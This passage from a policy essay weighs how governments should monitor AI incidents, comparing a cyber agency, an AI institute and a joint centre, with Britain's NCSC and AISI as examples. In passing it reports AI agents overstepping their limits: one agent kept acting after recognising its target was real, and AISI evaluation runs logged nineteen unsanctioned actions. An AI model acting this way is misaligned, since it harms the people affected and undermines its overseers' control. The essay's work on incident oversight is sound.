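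Access to models is even less dependable. Muncaster reports that after the United States blocked foreign testers, AISI was testing again by 12 October, on models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office credited work with developers and the US government. According to Conner, it is still unclear whether the unpublished American framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign monitor therefore can't promise continuous measurements of the strongest models. It can keep its own tests ready to run, agree in advance to use an ally's results, and put more effort into open-weight models, which no government can withdraw.

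The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that sharing risk information across borders and rehearsing for incidents were among the clearest gaps. Rehearsal would be easier to introduce, since it needs no access to anyone's model.

### Three options

A government could extend its cyber agency, extend its AI institute, or have the two run a joint centre. The table rates each option on the tasks a monitor has to perform, using Britain's institutions as the example.

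| Task | Extend the cyber agency | Extend the AI institute | Joint centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reports at any hour and warn victims | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Trace who or what broke in | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Measure what models can do | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Grade an agent's behaviour | Fair | Strong, except for its own tests | Strong, with the same exception |
| Write forecasts with stated probabilities | Strong | Fair | Strong |
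| Cover biology and other risks outside computing | Weak | Fair | Fair, better if health agencies join |
| Start quickly | Strong | Fair | Weak |

The case for the cyber agency is stronger than it appears from the table. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the summer's incidents. If that is right, most of the immediate work is ordinary security, which the NCSC already knows how to do. But Narayan also said that the affected organisations had met their countries' security standards, so the failures worth studying were mostly at the developers. Explaining why an agent carried on after recognising that its target was real requires professional model testers.

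AISI has that expertise, but it has also had incidents. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten of its evaluation runs. AISI responded well and, according to Narayan, drew on NCSC advice. But no institution should assess its own incidents, and AISI will have more of them because its work involves running dangerous agents.

A joint centre is the best of the three options for a country that has both institutions. Britain has moved partway towards one. Narayan's statement commits £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving agents, but does not give the split. The NCSC and AISI are working out the incident response together. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre is a precedent. Since 2003 it has brought together staff from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments, and it sets the terrorism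 threat level without needing ministers to agree.

Joint bodies fail in predictable ways. Staff on loan keep working for their home agency, lawyers take months to agree who may see what, and two chief executives each expect the other to act. An AI centre would need one head with a fixed term, its own budget and a law that lets it combine developers' reports with intelligence. Enforcement should stay with a separate regulator, and someone outside AISI should grade AISI's incidents.

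The United States is not ready for this. The June order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for its framework, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department, so nobody is clearly in charge. CISA is short of staff, and CAISSI receives no incident reports. The more realistic first step is to send AI reports to CISA, which is already building the system for its cyber rule, and have CAISSI's testers read the ones about agents. A country with no AI institute should extend its cyber agency's role to AI and arrange to borrow testers from an ally.

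Governments can test any of these arrangements before they legislate. Officials could send themselves the email that OpenAI sent to Services Australia, at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and record how long someone took to check the server, who else learned of it, and which official decided what to do next.
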